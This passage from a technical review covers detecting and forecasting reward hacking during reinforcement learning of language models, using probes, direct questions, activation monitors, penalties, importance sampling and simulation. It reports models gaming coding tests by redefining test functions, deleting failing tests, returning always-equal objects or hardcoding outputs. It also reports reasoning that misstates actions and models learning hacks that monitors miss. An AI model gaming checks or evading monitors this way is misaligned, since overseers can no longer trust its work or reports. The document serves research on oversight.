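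Length penalties are common in outcome-reward training, and on a plateau they can be the only reason failed attempts receive different rewards. The reasoning could get shorter and harder to read while the model learns nothing about the task. The penalty for drifting from the reference model may also affect the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to hack a coding environment after instructions not to. The model trained without this penalty hacked openly, while the one trained with it wrote reasoning that did not match its actions. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the text close to that of a model that did not hack, but a comparison of two runs can't establish this.

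## Probes and direct questions that detect reward hacking early

A model that never mentions a loophole in its reasoning may still describe it when asked, and its activations may show signs of it. Beigi and colleagues tested both possibilities in the coding run where hacking became sustained near step 164.

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model, was trained on programming competition problems whose tests had three planted loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to everything, quit before the tests had finished, or add a file that changes how the testing software behaves. The model was given only the problem statements.

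### The three parts of PRIME

The study is named after PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation), its term for a combination of three abilities. For each ability, the researchers ask the model a separate question about a given program.

| Ability | Question | Answer that scores highly |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Does this program solve the task? | A clear verdict |
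| Predicting acceptance | Would a limited set of tests accept it? | A prediction tied to something the tests check or miss |
| Spotting an exploit | Is there a way it could pass without doing the task? | A specific mechanism |

A programmer with all three abilities could write excellent honest code, so PRIME is a capacity for hacking that a model might not use.

The researchers first collected a fixed set of programs, including honest solutions, hacks and ordinary failures. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a task, one of the programs and one question, but no test results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answer from 0 to 5. In an audit, the scores agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on whether an answer deserved a 4 or more. The programs stay the same, so a change in the scores reflects a change in the model. The questions don't require successful rollouts, so researchers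 could ask them while the reward is still zero.

The same two judges scored the reasoning text in training rollouts for the same abilities. For the activations, Beigi and colleagues recorded the model's internal state h at the last token of each question, before it began to answer. The direction for an ability is

v = (average h for answers scoring 4 or 5) − (average h for answers scoring 0 or 1)

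and the activation score is the projection v·h/‖v‖, which measures how far a state lies along that direction.

### The order in which the signs appeared

| Ability | Step, direct questions | Step, activations | AUROC of the activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 | 0.86 |
| Predicting acceptance | 47 | 43 | 0.90 |
| Spotting an exploit | 103 | 96 | 0.85 |

All of these steps come well before step 164, but the step for judging correctness is less impressive than it looks, because a clear verdict scores well whether or not it is right. At step 40, after this ability had supposedly appeared, the model defended known hacks as correct solutions in 82% of its reasoning about them and admitted that they were wrong in only 11%. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. Honest training in programming should also produce clearer verdicts and better predictions about tests,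 whereas spotting an exploit is much more specific to hacking.

The joint score is the share of known hacks for which the model scores at least 4 on all three questions. It passed its threshold of 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Sustained hacking began sooner when the score was higher, within about 20 steps at scores near 0.55 and after more than 60 at scores near 0.15.

About 32.7% of the exploit recognition that the questions brought out was absent from the reasoning text. The model may have been hiding it, or may have worked out an exploit only when asked outright how the program could pass while failing the task. The activations can't settle this, because Beigi and colleagues recorded them while the model was reading the same question.

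### Checkpoints that look quiet

To test whether the joint score adds information beyond the current hack rate, the researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by both numbers. The table shows the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Middle joint score | High joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
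| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

One checkpoint with almost no hacking but a high joint score went on to hack more than another that had a low score but was already hacking in 15–30% of rollouts. This is the study's best evidence that direct questions add useful information. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that rarely hacks before training can still discover an exploit and amplify it quickly, so a low hack rate is not very reassuring.

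However, the comparison does not control for training step. The joint score rises over a run, so high-scoring checkpoints probably come from later in training, and some of their extra hacking may just reflect how close they were to step 164. Comparing checkpoints from the same step of different runs would be a fairer test.

### What happened when the reward changed

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks and the joint score was 0.74, and continued training each copy with a different reward.

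The researchers trained one copy of the model on the gold reward, which used the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the joint score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model.

Hacking may have returned quickly for reasons that the joint score doesn't measure. At a hack rate of 3%, about 39% of groups of 16 would contain at least one hack, so GRPO had plenty to reinforce as soon as hacks were rewarded again. The quiet checkpoints with low joint scores were hacking at similar rates but reached no more than 5% in 20 steps, which suggests that the score captures something relevant. But unlike those checkpoints, the copy had already had practice at writing hacks.

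The same experiment shows that the score can give a false alarm. For 80 steps it was twice the 0.35 threshold in a model that hardly hacked, and there is no reason to think the model would have resumed hacking under the gold reward. A high score means that the model can explain the exploit, but whether the model uses it depends on what behavior the reward reinforces.

In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left one open. Hacking moved to the open loophole, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks after 60 steps. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. With random rewards, the joint score fell within 70 steps to about 0.15, the level of an honest model. No copy received zero reward throughout, so the effect of a true plateau on the score is unknown.

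### Whether the warning would work in a live run

The activation scores appear to give the earliest warning, by four to seven steps, but that warning was not available during the run. Beigi and colleagues computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, 36 steps after sustained hacking began, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Directions fitted at the start of a run can go out of date, but the ones from step 200 do seem to influence behaviour. Removing all three directions from the model's activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and lowered general coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59, although ordinary failures also became more common.

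Direct questions don't have this problem, but the joint score requires a collection of known hacks to ask about. Building that collection takes a list of loopholes and a set of complete tests, and anyone who has both could close the loopholes before training. Someone with the complete tests could also run them on the rollouts. In this run, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, so the decline might have given a warning at about the same time as the joint score. The questions would be more valuable if they worked on the model's latest rollouts in an environment whose flaws nobody knew, but the study does not test whether they can forecast hacking there.

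The study reports no false alarm rate for its descriptive threshold of 0.35. Its 40 steps of warning are also counted back from when hacking became common, and the first hacks came much earlier. At step 40 in the paper's example, the model submits the object that equals everything. If the reward had been flat at zero until then, that hack would have been among the first rollouts to earn any reward, and a person reading those rollouts could have found it.

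The reward was rising and included partial credit, though the partial credit may matter less than the rise. In other coding runs, described below, hacking took over only slightly later with partial credit than with an all-or-nothing reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the model in those runs could already solve some of its problems honestly, so neither experiment tests a reward that stays flat near zero.

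### Monitors that read activations as the model writes

Questioning a model takes extra computation, and so far other models have scored the answers. A probe can use the activations that the model already computes while it writes a response.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for reward hacking from the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two copies using the features of each token. The monitor averaged the classifier's outputs over the last four layers and the whole response. They tested it on three models of seven or eight billion parameters.

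The monitor also worked on model copies not used to train it, whose own training data mixed hacking examples with ordinary ones. With 5% hacking examples, its F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. Signs of hacking were strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. The paper uses "early" to mean early in a response. Its models learned to hack from examples, so there was no period of training before hacking emerged, and the results don't show how much advance warning the monitor would give or whether it works while the reward is flat.

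The labels are another weakness. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels record which copy of the model wrote a response, regardless of what the response does. The classifier could therefore score well by recognising the style of the fine-tuning data.

Jiang and colleagues labelled the behaviour of Qwen3-8B in 173,561 attempts at programming problems. The model rarely took shortcuts without encouragement, so the prompts permitted them. The labels separate trying a shortcut from succeeding with it. For example, the model might delete a test that its program fails. The shortcut succeeds if the program passes the remaining tests. If the program fails another test, the attempt earns no reward, but the model has still tried to cheat.

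The distinction between attempted and successful hacks matters a great deal on a zero-reward plateau, where every hack fails. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognise attempts found them with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.998 when comparing responses to the same problem. Similar detectors trained only on successful hacks scored between 0.13 and 0.65, in most cases worse than chance, because failed attempts had been labelled as honest in their training data. The gap was much smaller on problems where the tests were read-only. A monitor for a plateau should therefore be trained on attempts, even though successful hacks are easier to label automatically.

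The HACKTRACE probe scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.987, or 0.997 when combined with other readouts and simple features of the finished code, and took a few milliseconds per response. A probe applied after asking the model whether it had answered truthfully was about as accurate but took roughly 30 milliseconds. On a different set of programming problems, the HACKTRACE probe's AUROC fell to 0.634, while a version that had done slightly worse in the original tests scored 0.917.

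### A probe built before hacking begins

A probe trained on hacked responses from the run it monitors cannot warn of the first hacks, because it needs them as training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built their probe in advance. They had a separate language model write three kinds of coding response: some that use an exploit, some that consider one and reject it, and some that never consider one. They ran these responses through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked, and trained the probe, a small network, on the resulting activations. The network compresses the response so far into a few numbers, and it learns to predict how these numbers will change and to mark the passages where an exploit is under way.

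They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the model that Golechha, Black and Bloom had trained with 360 steps of reinforcement learning, during which it learned to hack. The monitor's AUROC on individual tokens was 0.995. It flagged a response when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. Among 553 responses, it caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 responses contained passages related to hacking. In one, the model chose an exploit, but the response ended before it submitted any code.

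So a monitor can be ready before hacking starts and still work after training has changed the model. This removes the main objection to Beigi and colleagues' activation results, at least for one model. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew the exploits in advance and tested the monitor on a model that already hacked often. They do not report when it would first have raised an alarm during the 360 steps, or how well it would detect an exploit absent from the synthetic texts.

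### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

Training software can also act on a monitor's flags during a run, either by subtracting points from flagged rollouts or by excluding them from the reward-driven update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares these options in three environments where Qwen3-4B learns to hack without encouragement.

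| Environment | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing all tests, plus a little for code that compiles | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's answer, or half as much for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorse the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Biographies | Truth, quality and the number of facts, with double weight on the number | Invent facts |

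Each experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers and activations.

The first probes were too simple. Those that averaged activations over the whole response, or read only the last token, were highly sensitive to response length, so they were unreliable as responses grew during training. Those that scored each token separately did not provide a good overall score for a long response. The final design weights the most relevant tokens more heavily and produces one score per response.

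The probe's training data also mattered. A probe trained on general examples of deception had an AUROC of 0.84 on programming responses, while one trained on hacks from the same environment reached 0.98. At its usual threshold, the deception probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest responses. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes an earlier version of the environment, in which the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, or about once every four steps of 256 rollouts. At those rates, the deception probe would raise roughly 200 false alarms for each attempt it caught, which makes it a poor basis for early warning.

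Penalizing programs flagged by the deception probe or by a large language model judge did little to prevent hacking, even when the penalty equaled the reward for a correct program, and most runs still ended in hacking. Artificial monitors that made random errors worked as well or better with similar or lower accuracy, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would prevent hacking. These experiments and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) both found that training against a monitor can also teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

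Discarding hacks failed to prevent hacking in 4 of 10 runs, even with perfect labels. The labels covered only successful hacks, so the software kept rollouts that redefined the test function but failed anyway, as well as those that redefined it alongside a correct solution. The correct solutions still earned reward, so training also reinforced redefining the function. Jiang and colleagues describe the same labelling problem. *Steering RL Training* had reported that discarding with perfect labels worked, with hacking at 0.9%, but it used only three seeds.

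The full results of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* are more mixed than its ICML abstract, which describes improved monitors that cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. Wong and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and discarded the rollouts that probes flagged instead of penalising them. In medical chat, these changes reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced it by 86 points but the improved probe by only 9.

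Penalties worked better in studies whose monitors were trained on the kinds of exploit they had to detect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method kept hacking near zero for 720 steps in all three seeds, and an ordinary linear probe did about as well. With strong penalties, Jiang and colleagues cut the share of passing programs that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%.

### Penalties when honest success is rare

In the runs of Jiang and colleagues, a program that passes the visible tests earns 1, and the monitor subtracts up to λ. An honest failure earns 0, so when λ is below 1, even a hack that the monitor fully detects earns more than an honest failure. With λ at 0.5, 81% of passing programs still cheated.

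When the monitor is imperfect, whether hacking earns more than honest attempts depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Wong and colleagues work through a case with a reward of 3 for a correct program, 0.5 for code that compiles, a penalty of 3 for attempts the monitor flags, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success is worth more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. On a plateau where honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, they are worth only 0.23, so hacking earns more despite the monitor. The break-even success rate is 20%. If honest attempts almost never succeed, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 to make them worth more than hacks.

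Larger penalties cause their own problems. On a plateau, a monitor's penalties could be the main thing the model learns from. If all 16 programs in a group compile but fail and the monitor penalises one of them, the other 15 each get a positive advantage of 0.25, so training reinforces wrong answers because the monitor didn't flag them. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect responses.

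Discarding flagged responses avoids that problem but can lose rare successes. At the lowest threshold Wong and colleagues tried, the deception probe flagged about 40% of honest responses in the programming environment. If the software discards a group's only honest success, the remaining failures produce no update. At that threshold, it would discard about two in five such successes, which would prolong the plateau.

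Hard problems also made hacking more likely. Without a monitor, all ten runs on problems the model initially solved 20% of the time ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on problems it initially solved 49% of the time. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking became dominant about 70 steps later on the easier set. Honest successes compete with hacks for reinforcement, and a run near zero reward has very few honest successes.

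## Forecasting learning and reward hacking

The probes and questions described so far measure the current state of a run. Other methods forecast a run's later results, often before it begins, using the untrained model, earlier runs or a fitted curve. Some of these methods rank models or training recipes well, but none has predicted when reward will jump from near zero.

### Which problems will improve

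In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested the natural guess that training helps most on problems the model can almost solve already. The study covered 18 trained models, nearly all produced by reinforcement learning. Each started from one of two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Duan usually sampled 256 answers per competition problem from each base model and 64 from each trained one. The main analysis kept problems that the base model solved at least once but in less than 10% of attempts. Duan tried to predict the gain on each problem, meaning the rise in its success rate.

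A signal may predict gains badly because it is a poor signal, or because gains vary by chance from run to run and nobody could predict them. To separate these explanations, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged the gains within each half and correlated the two averages across problems. If that correlation is r, the average over all runs has a reliability of

R = 2r / (1 + r)

and no signal from before training should have a correlation with it above √R, the "noise ceiling". For example, halves that correlate at 0.68 give R = 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.90. Duan found ceilings close to that on both base models, so separate runs largely agree about which problems improve. A signal whose correlation is ρ then captures a share ρ²/R of the predictable variation. The table gives correlations with the average gain, on problems for which a larger model supplied a correct solution.

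| Signal available before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood of the solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Success rate of a larger model from the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The larger model's success rate was the best predictor, but it captured only 0.30 of the predictable variation on the first base model and 0.24 on the second. Combining all the signals did not improve on this. Labels for topic, number of steps and the need for a key insight captured about 0.02 on the first base model.

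Earlier runs predicted gains better. Duan held out each trained model in turn and predicted its gains from those of one model that another group had trained from the same base. The correlations averaged 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. Some of this advantage is an artefact, because Duan calculated both sets of gains by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so any error in that estimate shifts both in the same direction. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for the best single alternative.

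Someone planning a run could test an existing checkpoint with a few dozen attempts per problem and rank the problems by how much it improved on each. The checkpoint must come from the same base model, since gains on the study's two base models correlated at only 0.25. The study also leaves out problems the base model never solved, which matter most on a plateau, and it predicts how much a model will improve on a problem rather than when.

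### Which models will improve

On a single problem, pass@64 rises with the success rate, so pass@1 and pass@64 rank problems in the same order, but averaged over many problems they can rank models differently. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves each problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@64 of 99.9%, and reinforcement learning can learn from successes on every problem.

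Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, measured how much this matters. They gave copies of the same model different supervised training, then trained each with GRPO and compared average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. From n attempts with c successes, they estimated pass@k as

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One success in 256 attempts gives a pass@1 of 0.4% and an estimated pass@64 of 25%, though an estimate that rests on one success is very uncertain.

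On Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, pass@64 before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with accuracy afterwards, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1. High scores before reinforcement learning were misleading when they came from repeating the same examples or from training on short solutions. In one comparison, a model trained for eight passes over the supervised data scored higher before reinforcement learning than one trained for two passes, but visibly lower after it. The correlations exclude Qwen3-4B, whose copies all ended at similar accuracy regardless of their earlier scores.

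Early progress in reinforcement learning can also be a poor guide to the final result. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches led at first but finished behind runs with large batches. A response limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also slowed early progress but improved the final result.

These high correlations may not carry over to a plateau. Final accuracy is easier to predict than improvement because a model that starts with higher accuracy tends to finish with higher accuracy. In Duan's data, signals from before training captured 0.54 and 0.58 of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice their share for gains. On a plateau where every candidate starts near zero, starting accuracy can't separate them, so the lower figures for gains are probably the better guide.

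Evidence from weak models is also less consistent. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of school mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. But for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, and some runs did not improve at all, so pass@k alone could not predict whether a run would learn. The reported results exclude the runs that did not improve.

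### Fitting a curve to reward and compute

Once a run is improving, its own curve can support a forecast. Khatri and colleagues fitted the reward R on held-out problems, after an amount of compute C, with a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The largest test used a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to forecast the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0. Across three runs of the same recipe, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so a forecast difference of less than about 0.02 between two recipes means little.

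Those runs had no plateau. Reward climbed quickly from the start, and the fits left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so because the early rise didn't follow the curve. While C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

so early data can determine B and the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, but not A and C_mid separately. A high ceiling that is far off looks the same as a low ceiling that is close. The table shows two invented runs with R₀ = 0 and B = 2.

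| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 15%, midpoint 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.150% | 0.149% |
| 1,000 | 0.59% | 0.58% |
| 5,000 | 12% | 7.5% |
| 50,000 | 58% | 15% |

At 1,000 GPU-hours the two runs differ by less than 0.02 percentage points. Even with 16,000 test attempts, chance alone would typically move each reading by about 0.06 percentage points. If the reward has not measurably moved, the data can't determine the ratio, and they are equally consistent with a run that will never learn. Fitting software would still return an answer. Khatri and colleagues searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which suited their runs, but on a plateau that search would report a ceiling of at least 0.45 whatever the data.

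The sigmoid may also have the wrong shape for a sudden jump. With B = 2, close to some of the fitted values, reaching 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10%. In the toy model of the plateau, success rises from 10% to 90% in the last 3% of the time, which would require a B of about 170.

Even when reward is visibly rising, the curve may not show whether it has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B-Base. The fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, a run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while a run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for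 mathematics tests and less so for coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. The derivation assumes the policy has already learned to carry out its strategies, and it holds only while the probability of picking a valid strategy is within a limited range, so it does not justify expecting one sigmoid to describe a whole plateau and jump. A smooth curve also cannot predict a collapse, and Khatri and colleagues report that some of their design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours.

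### Predicting a policy from existing ones

A fitted curve predicts a score but not what the model will do to earn it. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the trained policy itself by combining policies that earlier runs trained on other rewards. If π_ref is the starting model and π_k is the policy trained on reward k, the prediction is

π_new ∝ π_ref · Π_k (π_k / π_ref)^α_k

Suppose the starting model, π_ref, gives a response a probability of 10%. A policy trained for correctness gives it 20%, and one trained for brevity gives it 15%. With both weights α equal to 1, the formula multiplies 10% by 2 and by 1.5 to get 30%, before rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is exact if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and each earlier run found the best policy under the same penalty for drifting from π_ref.

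Hamidieh and colleagues find the weights for an unfamiliar reward by scoring a sample of responses with it and fitting those scores to the log-ratios log(π_k/π_ref). Coverage is their term for the share of variation in the scores that the fit explains on fresh responses. On mathematics problems, where the new rewards combined correctness and length, the predicted policies came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of policies trained on those rewards, and within 15 tokens of their average response length.

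Rewards that were not combinations of the old ones were harder to predict. A prediction failed outright if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Outright failures occurred in 3 of 23 cases with high coverage and 15 of 27 with low coverage. Most of these tests used models with 0.6 billion parameters.

The method fails if every sampled response scores zero, because the fit then sets all the weights to zero and predicts no change, and the coverage formula divides zero by zero. It also cannot forecast a reward hack that is missing from the sample. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast could miss exploitation of rare rewards even when coverage is high, and they did not test whether the method predicts unintended effects.

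### Estimating the probability of a rare hack

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a behaviour that ordinary samples almost never contain. It draws samples from a different distribution, where the behaviour is common, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two distributions. In a 2026 experiment, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used this method to look for early signs of reward hacking.

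The model's reasoning begins with a prefix y, a few words long. Let p(y) be the probability that the monitored model writes this prefix itself, and q(y) the probability under the distribution that supplies the prefixes. The monitored model continues from each prefix, and E_i is 1 if attempt i ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The estimated hack rate on a problem, from m attempts, is

p̂ = (1/m) Σ_i E_i · p(y_i)/q(y_i)

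Suppose that in one of every million attempts, the model starts its reasoning with a certain plan to cheat, and that half of those attempts end in a hack. Finding one such hack by ordinary sampling would take about two million attempts. If q supplies that opening 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain about 50 hacks, each with a weight of 0.00001. Dividing their total weight by 1,000 gives an estimate of 5 in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

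The estimate is reliable only if q samples the prefixes that lead to hacks often enough. Suppose the model also has an innocent-looking opening that it uses once in 1,000 attempts and that ends in a hack 10% of the time. The true hack rate is then about 1 in 10,000. If q almost never produces that opening, the estimate stays near 5 in 10 million, about 200 times too low. The formula is still right on average, because the opening very occasionally appears with an enormous weight, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

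EleutherAI took its prefixes from a "donor", a copy of the original model, GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned on exploitative solutions with no reasoning attached. When the donor was asked to reason, it still wrote much like the original but was more likely to use exploits. The monitored model was another copy of GPT-OSS-20B, and its hack rate rose as it trained on examples of different exploits. The test problems had flawed checks, and each prompt contained a hint about the flaw. The table compares the estimates with the rates measured by ordinary sampling.

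| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

A low estimate does not show that a run is safe. Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, and between checkpoints 6 and 15 the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. The last estimate is above 1, so it cannot be a valid probability.

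The trend in the early estimates was more useful than their level. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a slope to these estimates and used it to predict whether the hack rate would later pass 10%, which it did in six of 16 cases. The slope had an AUROC of 0.90 over the first two checkpoints and 1.00 over the first three. With prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC over three checkpoints was only 0.52, about chance. Those prefixes were less natural to the monitored model and rarely led it to an exploit.

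A perfect score on these cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all six positive cases but only two of the ten negative ones came from the model trained on exploits. A score that only separated that model's cases from the rest, and ranked exploit types within it at random, would have an expected AUROC of 0.90. The improvement to 1.00 therefore depends on the two negative cases from that model.

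The experiment also used supervised training, which pushes the model towards exploits at every step, even if it has never produced one. An outcome reward doesn't do this while every attempt fails, so there may be no steady early trend on a plateau.

Most early hacks apparently came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6 contained no such word, and neither did 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15. By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7%. Prefixes that state a plan to cheat don't account for hacks that arise from ordinary reasoning, which helps explain the low estimates.

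### Simulating when hacking takes over

Smaller runs in the same environment can also provide a forecast for a planned run. *SimHack* forecasts the onset of hacking this way, defining onset as the first step where at least half of the rollouts are hacks. In its main environment, the model can pass programming problems by writing its own lenient version of the test function.

The hack rate before training does not determine when hacking takes off. In these experiments, a policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach a 50% hack rate than one that hacked less. The time a given policy took also varied widely when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the group size or the learning rate, and it varied by chance between repeated runs of the same recipe. One possible reason is that GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly when it is the only success in its group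 than when the group also contains honest solutions. How fast hacking grows therefore depends on what else the policy produces on the same problem, which changes during training.

The simulator follows these changes without a language model. For each problem, it stores the probability that an attempt is correct, a hack or neither, starting from the rates measured before training. At every simulated step it:

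- draws a group of outcomes for each problem that the recipe schedules;
- weights each outcome by its reward relative to its group, as GRPO does;
- shifts the odds of correct answers and hacks on every problem, including those not in the batch.

It learns from the reference runs how large these shifts should be, and how much a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. The same shift can change the hack rate by very different amounts. If 0.1% of attempts at a problem are hacks and 20% are correct answers, adding 3 to the log-odds of a hack relative to an attempt that is neither a hack nor correct raises the hack rate to 2%. Adding 3 again raises it to 29%.

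The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B, simulating each recipe 100 times. They compared the forecasts with real runs and tested how well five real runs of a recipe predicted another five.

| Forecast from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
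| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

One of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because hacking never took over and the final step counted as the onset in every run. Without that recipe, the simulator still does better, with an average error of about 13% compared with 27% for the other method. This is partly because the median of five runs is noisy.

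The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. That excludes the compute used to measure the starting rates, for which the researchers sampled 1,024 attempts on each of 992 problems. This is roughly as many attempts as 20 average runs of the larger model generate, but the same measurement can be used for every recipe that starts from the same model.

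They then used the simulator to choose training orders. In real runs, four hand-designed curricula that it favoured reached the onset of hacking 96.6% later, on average, than four simpler orderings. Accuracy without hacking, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. One of the simpler orderings put the most hackable problems first, so the benefit over a plain random order may be smaller. Across all eight orderings, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

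The simulator also identifies problems whose hacks are likely to spread. In a second environment, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. The top-ranked problem is to count the ways to colour a grid, and the hack returns the right numbers for three particular grid sizes and 0 for all others.

The forecasts require knowing the loophole and having a detector that labels hacks. They also cover only recipes that draw on the same pool of problems as the reference runs. If a behaviour never appears in the initial samples, the simulator assigns it a small, arbitrary positive probability, and the forecast of its growth depends partly on that value. The same would apply to correct answers on a zero-reward plateau. The models in these experiments wrote no chain of thought.

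Two ways of trying to shorten a plateau can make reward hacking start earlier. Hacking began earlier with larger groups, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include rare hacks as well as rare solutions. It also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. The proposed explanation is that this ordering concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with the hacks.

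## Deciding whether to continue, stop or intervene

No forecast gives the step at which a flat reward will jump, so someone has to decide during the plateau whether the run is worth its cost. The right decision depends on why the curve is flat. Waiting makes sense if successes are slowly becoming more common, but not if the verifier is rejecting every correct answer.

| Cause | Check | Response |
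|---|---|---|
| The verifier or answer parser rejects correct answers | Score known correct answers in the model's own format, and read some rejected rollouts | Repair the verifier |
| Success is out of reach | Count successes over many thousands of attempts, then try with most of a solution supplied | Add easier problems, partial credit or worked solutions |
| Success is rare but growing | Compare the number of successes in long stretches of training | Continue |
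| Exploration has collapsed | Compare the variety of answers to unsolved prompts with the starting model's | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings |
| Losses on some prompts cancel gains on others | Compare each prompt's success rate with its rate at the start | Change the mix of prompts |

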